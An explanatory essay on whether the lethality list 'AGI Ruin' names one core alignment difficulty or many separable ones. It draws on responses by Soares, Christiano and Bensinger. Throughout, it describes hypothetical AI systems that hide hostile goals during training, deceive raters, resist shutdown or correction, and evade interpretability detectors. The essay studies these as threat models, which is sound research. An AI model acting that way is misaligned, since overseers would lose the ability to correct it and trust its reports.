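# Do lists of lethal AI alignment problems describe one core difficulty or many separable ones?

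## What is a lethality list, and what would it mean for its items to share one core?

A lethality list is a long list of reasons to expect that attempts to align advanced AI will fail, and that the failure will be fatal. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what its developers intend, at least well enough that it does not kill everyone. The best-known such list is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the web forum LessWrong on June 5, 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. His 43 numbered items concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can learn and reason across as many fields as people can, and before long much better than they can.

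Readers have disputed the list ever since. In early 2026 a commenter on *How hard a problem is alignment?*, an essay on the same forum, was still trying to reconcile the list's "stark pessimism" with the more encouraging properties of current AI. Much of the dispute is about whether the technical items are aspects of one hard problem or separate problems that researchers can solve one at a time. Both descriptions are ambiguous, so people can argue for a long time before they notice that they mean different things.

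### What Yudkowsky claims

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some very large engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone at all survives. He does not ask for a proof of safety or a machine that shares human values exactly. He claims that the techniques researchers have are not on course to meet even this standard.

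He also denies that the problem is impossible. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. He compares the textbook's ideas to an improvement in neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind modern AI. For decades, researchers mostly built these networks with the sigmoid, a complicated component that passed learning signals poorly through many layers. The networks worked much better after researchers switched to the ReLU, which just outputs the larger of its input and zero. Yudkowsky expects the solutions to alignment to be similarly simple, and he expects nobody to find them in time. Although he refers to the textbook's simple ideas in the plural, the comparison doesn't show whether the field is missing one such idea or many.

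The original list assumes two background claims, which MIRI explains in a later edition. The first, orthogonality, is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever machine is not automatically kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals tend to call for the same means. A machine built only to make paperclips would still have reason to gather resources, improve itself, and appear friendly until it was nearly certain of winning. If both claims are right, developers have to achieve alignment on purpose.

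The 43 items fall into six groups:

| Items | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | Strategy: why somebody must solve the problem at full strength, under a deadline and without a second chance |
| 10–15 | Distribution shift: the leap from safe training to dangerous use |
| 16–24 | Outer and inner alignment: choosing the right objective, and getting a system to pursue it |
| 25–33 | Interpretability: reading a system's thoughts and checking its plans |
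| 34–36 | Assorted schemes that Yudkowsky thinks would fail |
| 37–43 | The state of the research field |

Two terms from the strategic items recur throughout the debate. The first critical try (item 3) is the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone, and nobody can correct a failure on that try. A pivotal act (item 6) is a large action, done with an aligned AI, that stops anyone else from building a lethal one. Yudkowsky's stock example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips AI runs on. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation. He thinks some such act is necessary because, two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

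Items 1 to 9 and 37 to 43 explain why humanity is badly placed, and they would apply to almost any lethal technology that was hard to control. The dispute about a single core is mainly about the 27 items in between, 10 to 36, which cover how AI systems learn, what happens inside them and which ways of controlling them could work. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a LessWrong essay, makes the same division (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). It treats the single critical try and the race between companies as reasons for alarm, but not as the technical barrier itself. Item 26, for example, blurs the line a little because it is partly about racing. Yudkowsky argues there that even if DeepMind learned that its model was planning to kill people and refused to run it, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world two years later.

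### Some of the items in plain words

Item 10 is about training. Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its outputs with a loss function, a formula that gives worse outputs a higher number, and repeatedly adjusting the system slightly to lower that number. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can do this with outputs that kill the people doing the scoring. Developers therefore have to train the system where mistakes are harmless, and its good behaviour has to carry over to places where they are not. This difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets is called a distribution shift, and machine-learning systems often perform badly after one. *The hard core of alignment* gives the example of a cat detector that was trained on indoor phone photos and would probably fail on a drone.

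Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that expresses what the developers want. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, one reader's reorganized version of the list, illustrates a failure with a cleaning robot whose objective is to see no mess, which it can achieve by closing its eye. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue the objective, assuming the developers chose a good one. In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an objective does not ensure this. He cites human evolution as evidence, since natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes for a very long time, yet it produced people who invented contraception.

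Corrigibility, the subject of item 23, means that an AI system lets its operators correct it or shut it down. This is difficult to achieve because nearly any task gives a system a reason to stay switched on. A robot told to bring coffee, for example, can't do so once it has been shut down. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to cause it.

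Item 27 concerns interpretability, the attempt to work out what a system is thinking from the numbers inside it. Suppose developers build a detector for hostile plans and then train the system until the detector stops finding any. Yudkowsky argues that this training would partly reduce hostile plans and partly produce ones that the detector misses.

A reader could reasonably take these for four difficulties or for one. Item 10 is about a gap between two settings, and item 27 is about an instrument that degrades when developers train against it, so the two might well need different specialists. Yet all four fit into one short story in which a system picks up a goal of its own during training, hides it while weak, resists correction, and acts on it once strong. That suggests a shared core, but one story can include several separate problems, as a burglary story can include a lock, a dog and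 a getaway car.

### Where the number 43 comes from

Yudkowsky opens by apologizing for not producing a well-organized account. He says he tried several times and failed because people have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable and want different points addressed first. So he settled for a "poorly organized list of individual rants", meant to contradict the false things that different people believe.

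The length of the list partly reflects the variety of hopes in its audience, which matters to anyone who wants to count problems. Item 36 responds to people who hoped to keep a dangerous AI in a box, cut off from everything except a few human operators. Item 35 responds to people who hoped to set AIs to check one another. If nobody had ever proposed boxing, the list might have been one item shorter without the world being any less dangerous. A real hazard could also be missing from the list because no popular hope depended on ignoring it.

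The items also overlap. In items 7, 11 and 30, Yudkowsky says, in slightly different settings, that no one could perform a pivotal act by weak and safe means. He introduces item 17 as a more general form of item 16.

Other versions describe much the same danger but count its parts differently. The later edition from MIRI drops the apology, promises "key difficulties", and stops numbering at item 36, replacing the last seven of the original 43 items with a few paragraphs of prose. It keeps the sentence about contradicting false beliefs, and near the start it traces the whole danger to orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* groups the problems with interpretability under a single heading. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, another pessimistic essay, describes the original as emphasizing "specific open technical problems" over the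 basics, and gives ten reasons instead.

So the number of items is poor evidence for either side. The list has 43 items partly because Yudkowsky was answering many people, so its length is weak evidence of 43 separate obstacles. The repetition among the items is also weak evidence of a single underlying problem, since someone answering many people in a hurry will repeat himself whether he has one problem in mind or thirty.

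### Five meanings of "one core"

In this debate, a core is a single difficulty that is supposed to generate most of the items on a list or stand in the way of solving them. This definition covers several claims that are easy to confuse, and an invented example helps distinguish them.

A storm floods a small boat, and afterwards the bilge pump, the radio and the engine don't work. Salt water has ruined the wiring that feeds all three and has also seized the engine's starter motor. New wiring would fix the pump and the radio, but the engine also needs a new starter motor, so it takes two repairs to fix the three faults.

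Whether the boat's faults share one core depends on what "core" means. They have one cause, the flood, but no single solution, because new wiring leaves the engine dead. The wiring is still a bottleneck, meaning a problem that every successful plan must solve even though solving it may not be enough. The faults do not reduce to a single problem, since a method for replacing wires does not also free a starter motor. One repair also predicts some repairs better than others, since a pump that works again is a good sign for the radio and a much weaker one for the engine.

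The same two faults could also have had separate causes, if rats had chewed the wiring last winter and the starter motor had worn out with age. The fixes would be the same, but the faults would no longer share a cause. Success with one fault can also predict success with the other even when the two have different causes and need different fixes. For example, a surveyor might find that boats in a harbour with working radios nearly always have working engines, because owners with money keep both in repair.

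On the causal reading, one fact about advanced AI produces most of the technical items on the list. *The hard core of alignment* is partly a search for such a core, the "underlying principles which generate such lists". Finding the cause would not necessarily help anyone remove it. In item 28, for instance, Yudkowsky observes that a powerful AI searches through options that people do not consider, so people cannot check them all. This ability plausibly produces several of the other problems on the list, but it is also much of the reason for wanting a powerful AI.

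A shared solution would be more useful. A dependable way to give a system a chosen goal and have it keep that goal would presumably resolve much of items 16 to 24 at once. But a solution should count only if it leaves a system capable enough to be worth having. Otherwise, never building AGI would count as a shared solution to all 27 technical items, even though it wouldn't show that they were one problem. Yudkowsky makes the related point in item 5 that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop anyone else from destroying the world.

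The idea of reduction comes from computer science. Problem A reduces to problem B if there is a way to turn any method for solving B into a method for solving A. A problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and every other member reduces to it. For example, the NP-complete problems are a large family that includes problems in scheduling, packing and routing. An efficient method for any one of them would yield an efficient method for all, even though they look unrelated. *The hard core of alignment* compares a hard core to a complete problem, but cautions that there may be many complete problems, complete for unclear reasons, so finding one may not teach anybody much.

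If every other problem reduces to X, then X is at least as hard as any of them. Building an AI that does whatever its user would want after full reflection might well be complete for alignment in this sense, but it would be a terrible place to start. Yudkowsky also does not state his items precisely enough for anyone to prove a reduction between them, so "reduction" is only a metaphor for now.

Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director when the list appeared, holds the position closest to the bottleneck reading. His candidate for the bottleneck is that capabilities (what an AI system can do, whatever its aims) generalize further than alignment does. The "sharp left turn" is his name for the point where capabilities start to reach far beyond training and alignment does not follow. He thinks every viable plan will probably have to deal with it. He also places it "slightly upstream" of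 two other central challenges, directing an AGI at a chosen objective and making it corrigible, which is closer to a claim about causes. But he does not say that one solution would be enough, and in the same essay he expects success to require overcoming a variety of technical, sociopolitical and moral hurdles.

*The hard core of alignment* also makes a bottleneck claim. It defines a hard core as a common stumbling block for all approaches, as opposed to "a bunch of unrelated things" that make each approach hard independently. One of its arguments is that so many failed proposals suggest a common cause. This seems weak as it stands, because most proposals in a young field would fail anyway, and they could fail just as often for unrelated reasons. It would be better evidence of a bottleneck if critics who examined the failed proposals separately kept finding the same flaw.

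On the remaining reading, which is purely statistical, teams or techniques that succeed on one item tend to succeed on the others, whatever the reason. This reading bears most directly on the odds of survival, because the chance of solving all of several problems depends heavily on whether successes on them are correlated.

Some of these readings support others. If solving one problem would solve the rest, success with it predicts success with them. A bottleneck also produces some correlation, because a team that fails there fails overall. Correlation alone is much weaker evidence for the other readings, since it could come from a common cause or from one team having the resources to solve every problem.

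The list could also reduce to a few core problems. A commenter on *The hard core of alignment* replied that there are "several core problems" and offered a list described as very partial. If the 27 technical items came down to four or five, a single insight probably wouldn't resolve them all, and the work probably wouldn't divide into 27 manageable projects.

### What it means for problems to be separable

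Problems are separable when people can solve them one at a time and the earlier solutions still hold while they work on the later ones. Some years before Yudkowsky's list, Hoang (2018), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, hoped to break alignment into subproblems "sufficiently orthogonal" (independent of one another) for researchers to tackle each separately and then combine the results. His roadmap has five steps: collecting data, inferring the likely state of the world from the data, learning how desirable people find each state, designing rewards to match, and training a system to act on those rewards.

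For this hope to hold, each group's solution has to keep working once the others add theirs and as the system becomes more capable, and the combined solutions have to amount to aligned AI. It isn't enough that different groups can work on different steps this year. Even if the problems are separable, a developer who solves four out of five may still end up with a lethal system, because, as Hoang notes, the weakest component often limits the robustness of the whole.

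Several of the technical items amount to arguments that solutions will not hold. In item 12 Yudkowsky warns that a problem may recur after a first patch suppresses it, and in item 15 that a fast gain in capability may break many safeguards at roughly the same time. Fixes can also interfere with each other. If item 27 is right, a team that trains away the visible signs of hostile plans may improve a system's behaviour somewhat but make another team's detector less reliable.

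Problems that people must solve in sequence are a less obvious case. On the flooded boat, nobody can test the new starter motor until the wiring carries current. Deception, where an AI changes its outward behaviour to look aligned, may work similarly. In item 13 Yudkowsky guesses that deception is about typical in how early it appears, which would mean that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence first appear after it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, grants that people who fail to solve deception will not notice the later problems. He does not think this changes the overall chance of success, because failing to solve deception would already be fatal, and people who solve it can go on to study the rest.

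Problems like these are still separable if the fix for deception holds during the later work and there is enough time between steps. Deception would then be a bottleneck and also separable from the problems that come after it. So a claim that some problem has to be solved first is not necessarily a claim that there is only one problem.

The time between steps depends on circumstances, which is why the first critical try matters here. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often conflates two claims about it. Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on that try, but rejects the idea that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. Whether the problems are separable in practice depends on those experiments. If all the problems first appeared together on the critical try, it would not help that researchers with a century to spare could have solved them one by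 one. Yudkowsky thinks a hundred years and unlimited retries would be enough, so his pessimism is compatible with the problems being separable in principle.

Problems can therefore share a core and still be separable. The flooded boat's faults have one cause, but a mechanic can repair them in turn. Problems can also have separate causes and still need to be solved together. If a patient has two unrelated diseases and the usual drug for each makes the other worse, the doctor has to treat them together. Evidence about whether the items on the list have a common source therefore leaves open whether researchers can take them one at a time.

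### What would tell the readings apart

To test for a common cause, researchers would strengthen or weaken the suspected cause in an experimental system and measure how the failures change. If it causes many of the items, several kinds of failure should increase or decrease together, including kinds that nobody was targeting. To test for a shared solution, developers would apply a technique designed for one failure and measure its effect on the others, while checking that the system has not simply become less capable. The two tests can disagree. On the boat, the flood caused the starter motor to seize, but new wiring would not fix the motor.

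To show that one item reduces to the supposed core, someone would have to write down a procedure that turns any solution of the core into a solution of that item. An analogy between the two is not enough. A bottleneck claim is easiest to attack with a counterexample, since one successful alignment plan that avoided the supposed bottleneck would refute it. To test the statistical reading, researchers would compare many models from many developers and check whether the failures rise and fall together after controlling for the models' size and the developers' funding and care. Without those controls, any correlation they find may only reflect these differences.

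Whether alignment problems are separable has to be tested over time. Developers would leave the first fix in place, add the second, make the system more capable, and then measure the first problem again. If old failures keep returning, the problems are not separable in practice, even if their descriptions are very different.

All of these tests have to use systems that cannot yet kill everyone, and the two sides disagree about how much can be learned from such systems. If Yudkowsky is right in items 12 to 14, some of the worst problems will be absent from weaker systems, so failing to find them there means little. Soares says in advance that a language model's success in answering moral questions is not much evidence either way about the difficulty of alignment. He concedes that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now are likely to keep doubting it until it is too late. Christiano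 expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, with no single drastic jump, which would make experiments with weaker systems much more informative. Most people would give some weight to a fix that still works after three successive increases in capability, but on Soares's account the increase that matters may not be among them.

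## How do the items on Yudkowsky's list depend on one another?

Readers can find some of the dependencies among the items by analyzing the argument, without any experiment. If one item is a premise of another, an objection to the first also weakens the second. If two items separately support the same conclusion, refuting one still leaves the other to support it. Yudkowsky rarely states these links, so any account of them is partly interpretation.

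### A chain and a stack

Most of the strategic items form a chain. It starts with the claims that AGI will not stop at the human level (item 1) and that a capable enough system could turn as little as an internet connection into overwhelming power (item 2). Computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so other developers will soon be able to build such a system too (item 4). A developer therefore cannot make the world safe by building something weak and harmless (item 5), and has to use a strong AI for a pivotal act (item 6). No AI weak enough to be safe could perform such an act (item 7). The developer also cannot train in only the useful abilities since, in Yudkowsky's example, any method for driving red cars also works for blue ones (item 8). So the developer has to run a system that could kill everyone, and rely on its design to prevent this (item 9).

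One false item in this chain can undermine several others. For example, if governments could stop everyone from building AGI, item 4 would be false, and items 5, 6 and 9 would lose their justification. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a 2022 survey of eight researchers at the AI company DeepMind, one respondent agreed with item 5 only on the assumption that item 4 holds.

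Item 10 connects the earlier items to the technical ones. Developers can't learn from a fatal mistake (item 3), and the AI will be in a position to make one (item 9), so alignment trained in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones (item 10). Item 11 adds a second reason it has to carry over, which is that training on the real task would cost too much. Developers also wouldn't get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice.

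Items 16 to 33 are mostly independent of one another. Yudkowsky says that item 16 is "sufficient on its own" to rule out whole categories of naive proposals, even if one ignores many of the other items, and he makes a similar claim for item 10. If he is right, rejecting those proposals does not require a long chain of premises.

Some items on the list repeat, generalize or apply others. In item 18 Yudkowsky argues that a reward signal is an unreliable guide to whether an AI did what people wanted, because an AI can also earn a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give the reward. Item 19 makes the more general point that developers have no known way to make a system care about particular things in the world, as opposed to its own inputs and rewards. A system that learns to want a webcam to show the right picture, for instance, may be satisfied by worlds that are deadly to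 everyone outside the frame. Items 21 and 22 both conclude that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and item 22 gives part of the explanation. The second half of item 24 largely repeats item 23 on corrigibility. Item 28 is about the options that people fail to consider, and items 29 and 30 apply it to the real world and to pivotal acts.

Other items have little to do with one another. Item 20 is about human raters, who make regular and predictable errors. A system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would learn the errors too. Item 27 is about what happens when developers train against a detector of hostile thoughts. Refuting item 27, or solving the problem it describes, would not affect item 20. But the two problems could still have a common cause, even though the arguments for them are independent.

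### Where Yudkowsky says the danger comes from

Yudkowsky names a main source of danger in several places, and it is not always the same one. In item 3 he writes that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. In item 10 he attributes "a huge amount of lethality" to the leap from safe training to dangerous use, at least for anything resembling present methods. In item 21 his "central result" is that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize far. In his preamble he says the lethal problem is that nobody has the textbook from the future.

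These statements conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a skydiver jumps without a reserve parachute and dies when the main parachute's fabric tears at high speed, and engineers had tested the design only at low speed. An investigator could blame practically all of the death on the missing reserve, the tests or the fabric, because fixing any one of them would probably have saved the skydiver. The missing reserve corresponds to item 3, the low-speed tests to item 10 and the fabric to item 21.

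The three items are not three independent claims, however. Item 10 nearly follows from item 3. Developers have to train in safe conditions because a failure in dangerous ones would be fatal. Yudkowsky suspects that some version of this would hold even outside today's machine learning, since nobody would choose to work on a live, unaligned superintelligence.

Items 3 and 21 are independent. Item 3 concerns the consequences of an error, and item 21 concerns how likely one particular error is. If item 21 were false, alignment might carry over well enough for the first critical try to succeed, even if item 3 were true. If only item 3 were false, developers could watch alignment fail, fix it and try again. So these passages contain one argument with two main premises, items 3 and 21, which item 10 connects.

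The wording of item 3 also bears on the number of problems. Yudkowsky says that people have to "get a bunch of key stuff right on the first try", and adds that no authority can tell them which things are key. Having only one try would be dangerous even if there were only one thing to get right, but much more dangerous if there are many and some are unknown, which seems to be what he has in mind.

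Item 24 is the clearest sign that Yudkowsky sees more than one obstacle. He describes two approaches to alignment that he says fail for "two different sets of reasons". The first is to build a sovereign, an AI that wants what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further, so it can safely ignore attempts to stop it. The second is to build a corrigible AGI, which accepts correction and need not share all human values. He thinks the sovereign is out of reach because human values are too complicated to teach on a first try. He thinks the corrigible AGI is a little more workable but still lethally hard, because accepting correction conflicts with what a capable reasoner would otherwise do. He compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it understands the subject, then training it to accept, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar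 problems, but he expects it to fail on new ones.

The obstacle to building a sovereign is different from the obstacle to building a corrigible AGI. If human values were simple enough to write down briefly, that would help the builders of a sovereign a great deal and the builders of a corrigible AGI hardly at all. The reverse would be true of a sound formula for accepting shutdown. The two obstacles are still somewhat related, because Yudkowsky's argument against the sovereign includes the need to succeed on the first try, and his argument against the corrigible AGI includes a failure to generalize. Both groups of builders would also need a way to get the chosen goal into the system, which is the subject of items 16 to 19.

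Item 24 describes an obstacle to each of two approaches to alignment. Either approach would be enough, so a plan has to overcome only one of the obstacles.

### If capabilities do not rise fast

In item 41, Yudkowsky says that some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction. We can test how much a mistake would matter by supposing that only one item is false and checking which of the other arguments still work.

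Item 15 is a good candidate because the speed of AI progress is widely disputed. It claims both that capabilities will probably rise fast at some point and that a fast rise may break many of the conditions alignment depended on at about the same time. An alternative is that capabilities rise in small steps, with time for tests after each one.

Item 12, that operating at high intelligence is a drastic shift from operating at low intelligence, would still be true of the difference between today's systems and a superintelligence, which would have options that today's systems lack. But developers would reach superintelligence in stages, and could adjust their methods at each stage. An early patch might still fail later, as Yudkowsky warns, though developers would have a better chance of finding out which patch had failed, because less would have changed since the last test.

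Item 13, that many problems will not appear naturally in safe systems, concerns the order of events more than their speed. A problem that first appears beyond the lethal level does so whether developers take a week or ten years to reach that level. As a remedy, Yudkowsky discusses provoking the late problems early, in a laboratory. Researchers would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work when the problems arise naturally. Small steps in capability would help most with the solutions, since each laboratory system would closely resemble its successor, and less with prediction.

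Small steps in capability also do not guarantee small steps in behaviour. In item 14 Yudkowsky points out that a system may not have a real option of killing its programmers and taking over until it can succeed. Suppose a hostile system would attack only if its chance of success were above 95 percent. That chance could rise by one percentage point a month for years, and the system's behaviour would still change in a single month. Item 14 therefore still applies without item 15, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that gradual progress will keep AI safe.

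Item 21 still holds as a claim about direction, because a gap between capabilities and alignment could open slowly as well as suddenly. But if it opened slowly, developers could keep retraining the system, and the outcome would depend on whether they closed the gap faster than it grew.

The evidence for item 21 is weakened more. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution, which he describes in item 15 as very fast. By his rough figures, farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and people's behaviour still helped spread their genes reasonably well. Then a great deal of technology, including contraception, arrived much too quickly for natural selection to respond. If AI developers can respond between steps, human evolution is a poorer guide to what they will face.

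Fast gains thus make the problems in items 12, 13 and 21 worse, but none of those items depends on them. They matter more for whether the problems are separable, because people could hardly solve the problems one at a time if many safeguards failed at once. Without the fast gains in item 15, people might be able to, but only if they used the time they had, and under item 4 a developer with close rivals might skip the tests.

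### If nobody needs a pivotal act

According to items 5 and 6, someone has to save the world by one decisive act with a dangerously strong AI, called a "pivotal act". MIRI's 2025 edition changes the term to "pivotal use" in items 6 and 7 and keeps "pivotal act" in items 11 and 30, but the argument is the same. The claim would be wrong, and could be deleted from the list, in two quite different futures. Governments might stop everyone from building dangerous AGI, in which case item 4 would be wrong too. Or strong AI might spread, and laws, monitoring and more limited AI systems might be enough to contain the failures.

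Item 7 then no longer matters. It may well be true that no weak system could prevent all other AGI, but nobody would need a system to do that. Item 9 also loses its force, because careful developers would no longer have to run systems able to kill everyone, though some developers might still do so, perhaps for profit.

Only part of item 11 still holds. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to build nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) must generalize far beyond its training, because developers could not afford a million failed attempts. This would still be true of nanotechnology, but developers could choose other tasks, for which trials are cheap and mistakes are harmless, and train the system on something close to its real work.

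Item 30 contains a general point and a conclusion about pivotal acts. The general point is that when an AI makes a plan that people could not have made, it uses knowledge they lack, so they cannot work out all of the plan's effects. Yudkowsky concludes that no output people can check would be powerful enough to save the world. This conclusion would be irrelevant if many modest outputs that people could check would be enough instead. The general point would still hold, but it is hard to tell apart from items 28 and 29.

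Some items that do not mention pivotal acts also depend on whether weak systems would be enough. In item 32 Yudkowsky argues that developers probably cannot make a powerful system purely by imitating human text, and in item 36 that a box can hold only a relatively weak AGI. These objections are strong if weak systems are useless, but much milder if weak systems would be enough. In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, says more generally that the difficulty of alignment depends on the difficulty of the task the AI must do, which in turn depends on what it would take to end the period of acute danger.

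Dropping the assumption that a pivotal act is needed therefore affects more of the list than dropping the assumption of fast gains. But it mainly helps developers who are willing to stay within limits. If strong AI spreads and someone runs an unaligned system at full strength without needing to, the technical items still apply in full to that system.

### What survives both deletions

The table sorts all 43 items into clusters and gives the effect of each deletion.

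| Cluster | Items | Without fast gains | Without a pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of AGI | 1, 2, 8 | Item 1 weaker | Unchanged |
| One try and a deadline | 3, 4 | More warning before the try | Less reason to make the try |
| Need for a dangerously strong AI | 5–7, 9, 11, 30 | Mostly unchanged | Mostly lapses |
| Leap from safe to dangerous conditions | 10, 12–15 | 15 goes; 10, 12 and 13 weaker; 14 stands | Applies only to those who run dangerous systems |
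| Gap between capabilities and alignment | 21, 22 | May open slowly | Matters less for weak systems |
| Installing a goal | 16, 17, 19 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Judging results | 18, 20, 28, 29 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Seeing inside | 25–27, 31, 33 | Unchanged | Item 26 weaker |
| Shared values or corrigibility | 23, 24 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Particular schemes | 32, 34–36 | Unchanged | 32 and 36 weaker |
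| State of the field | 37–43 | More time to improve | Mostly unchanged |

Items 16 to 20, 23, 28 and 31 remain almost intact after both tests, as do several of the items on interpretability. In most of them, people cannot determine what they need to know from what they can observe. Developers can score a system's outputs, but many different inner goals could produce the same outputs (16 and 17). Rewards do not reliably reflect what happened in the world (18 and 19), and raters' opinions contain errors (20). People can examine a plan without foreseeing its results (28), and they can watch how a system behaves without learning what it is hiding (31).

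The theme would be more useful if it led to a single solution. Suppose researchers had a perfect instrument for reading a system's thoughts. Items 25, 31 and 33, which concern opaque, deceptive and alien thinking, would largely disappear. Items 16 and 17 would become much easier, because developers could score a system on its actual goal instead of its outputs. The instrument would help less with item 28, since a plan can be legible and still too long for anyone to check. It would not correct the raters' mistakes about what is good.

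Corrigibility fits the theme worst. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for it, and the people who write a formula can see everything in it. Better instruments might show that a system was going to resist correction, but they would not provide a design for a system that would not resist. Choosing values for a sovereign is similar, because people could know exactly which goal a system has and still not know which goal to give it.

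So the remaining items include one large family of problems about observation and at least two problems mostly outside it. That is far fewer than 27 separate problems, but the grouping is by theme and depends on an imaginary instrument. Real instruments are imperfect, and if item 27 is right, they get worse when developers train against them. Researchers might have to make progress on each problem in the family separately.

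### Bensinger's two shorter versions

In the spring of 2023, Bensinger wrote two shorter versions of the case for disaster. His choices are informative because he agrees with most of Yudkowsky's conclusions and was trying to keep what mattered. Both versions are about what he calls STEM-level AGI, an AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at least roughly as well as people can.

The first of the ten reasons in Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from April, makes much the same claim as items 1 and 2, that AGI would probably outperform human scientists immediately or very soon. Bensinger then argues for instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky had assumed. He asks the reader to imagine a plan drawn at random from all the plans that would achieve some extremely hard goal, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying out the plan would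 very probably kill everyone, because most successful plans include gathering resources and removing threats. On this account, the danger comes from the task itself and does not require the AI to have anything like self-awareness.

He next argues that machine learning is on course to produce systems whose plans are closer to these random plans than to human ones, and that human plans differ because of complicated machinery in the human brain. These two reasons overlap with items 16, 32 and 33. Another reason combines parts of items 10, 17 and 25: developers cannot see inside their systems, they train on outward behaviour, and they cannot show an AGI real examples of an AGI killing people so that it learns not to. He condenses the complaints about the field in items 37 to 43 into a single reason, that few people take the risk seriously. He adds two reasons with no close equivalent among Yudkowsky's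 items, that AGI may arrive within years or a couple of decades and that complex software usually fails in ways its makers did not expect.

Bensinger omits much of the original list or only refers to it. He mentions pivotal acts only in passing, as a task "that saves the world". The single critical try, corrigibility, training against detectors and the schemes of items 34 to 36 get no reasons of their own. He covers most of these by saying that there are many large, visible difficulties and citing Yudkowsky's list and Soares's essay on the sharp left turn.

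He says that each of his ten difficulties seems addressable individually and that their combination makes the situation so dark, which suggests separate problems. But a few lines later he says the core concern fits into a tweet: AI will probably far exceed human scientific ability, nobody is on track to know how to aim it, and an AI with the wrong aim will tend to seek control of all resources. The tweet is a fair summary but weak evidence of a single technical problem, because the word "aim" covers the whole difficulty of items 16 to 33. One could summarize the difficulty of curing cancer just as briefly, by saying that doctors do not know how to kill the tumour and spare the patient, even though hundreds of tumours might need different treatments.

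Bensinger's other version, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, is a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for a standard statement of the argument with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger warns that people who expect disaster do so because of many separate lines of evidence, and that the deductive form is mainly a way to organize discussion. Slightly simplified, his premises are:

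1. By default, a STEM-level AGI that understands its situation and does not value human survival will want to kill everyone if it can.
2. By default, such an AGI will not value human survival.
3. By default, developers will soon make these systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If these three defaults hold and no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes before STEM-level AGI, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
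5. Such a breakthrough very likely will not come in time.

"Early" means within five years of a developer correctly recognizing that it could build such a system within a year. Bensinger attributes much of the difficulty to this time pressure, so his argument keeps part of item 15 but does not require a sudden leap. He moves the need for a pivotal act into the supporting claims.

He also assigns Yudkowsky's items to the premises. Items 1 and 2 support the premise about early capabilities, with item 4 in a footnote. Items 7 and 9 support the claim that developers will find it hard to make an AGI want to carry out a pivotal act safely. Items 8 and 11, and Yudkowsky's remarks on corrigibility, support the claim that even careful developers will struggle to remove the dangerous incentives. He puts most of the rest (items 3, 5, 6, 10 and 12 to 33) under the single claim that developers will find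 it hard to give an AGI goals good enough to prevent disaster. He does not cite items 34 to 43 by number.

By this count, 23 of the 27 technical items support a single claim. That does not show that they share one core difficulty, because the claim is the conclusion they are meant to prove and does not explain why they are true. Bensinger says that many of the arguments support several premises and that his placement of them is somewhat arbitrary. The 23 items behave like a stack, since refuting five of them would still leave 18 reasons for the same conclusion.

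More tellingly, Bensinger could not merge premises 1 and 2, which correspond roughly to the two approaches in item 24. If developers could remove an AGI's incentive to seize control, they could survive even if it didn't share their values. If they could give it the right values, the incentive would no longer lead it to kill them. Bensinger's argument requires both premises, so its conclusion would not follow if developers solved either problem well enough.

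The problem of incentives partly turns into the problem of values if developers try to remove the incentive by building a mild AGI, one that limits how hard it pursues its goals. Bensinger replies that they would then have to make it want to stay mild, which is an unusually hard case of giving an AI a chosen goal. He does not think every approach has this problem. He would put more probability on an AGI being safe if it did not represent humans in its thinking at all, with other safeguards in place, and such a system would be safe without valuing human survival.

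## What does the sharp left turn claim, and how much of the list does it cover?

Soares published his essay on the sharp left turn, *A central AI alignment problem*, in June 2022, the same month as Yudkowsky's list. The essay develops items 21 and 22 of that list, in which Yudkowsky claims that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI that becomes good enough at physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world more or less on its own. Its abilities would extend far beyond the situations it trained on, and it probably wouldn't have been trained specifically for its most impressive feats. He expects that, at the same moment, the properties that made it look aligned will turn out to be shallow.

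An AI could undergo the sharp left turn by improving its own design, but Soares does not think it has to. People cannot redesign their brains, yet they far outperform other animals. He has in mind the kind of general intelligence that people have and chimpanzees lack. People used it to reach the Moon, although natural selection never selected them for building rockets.

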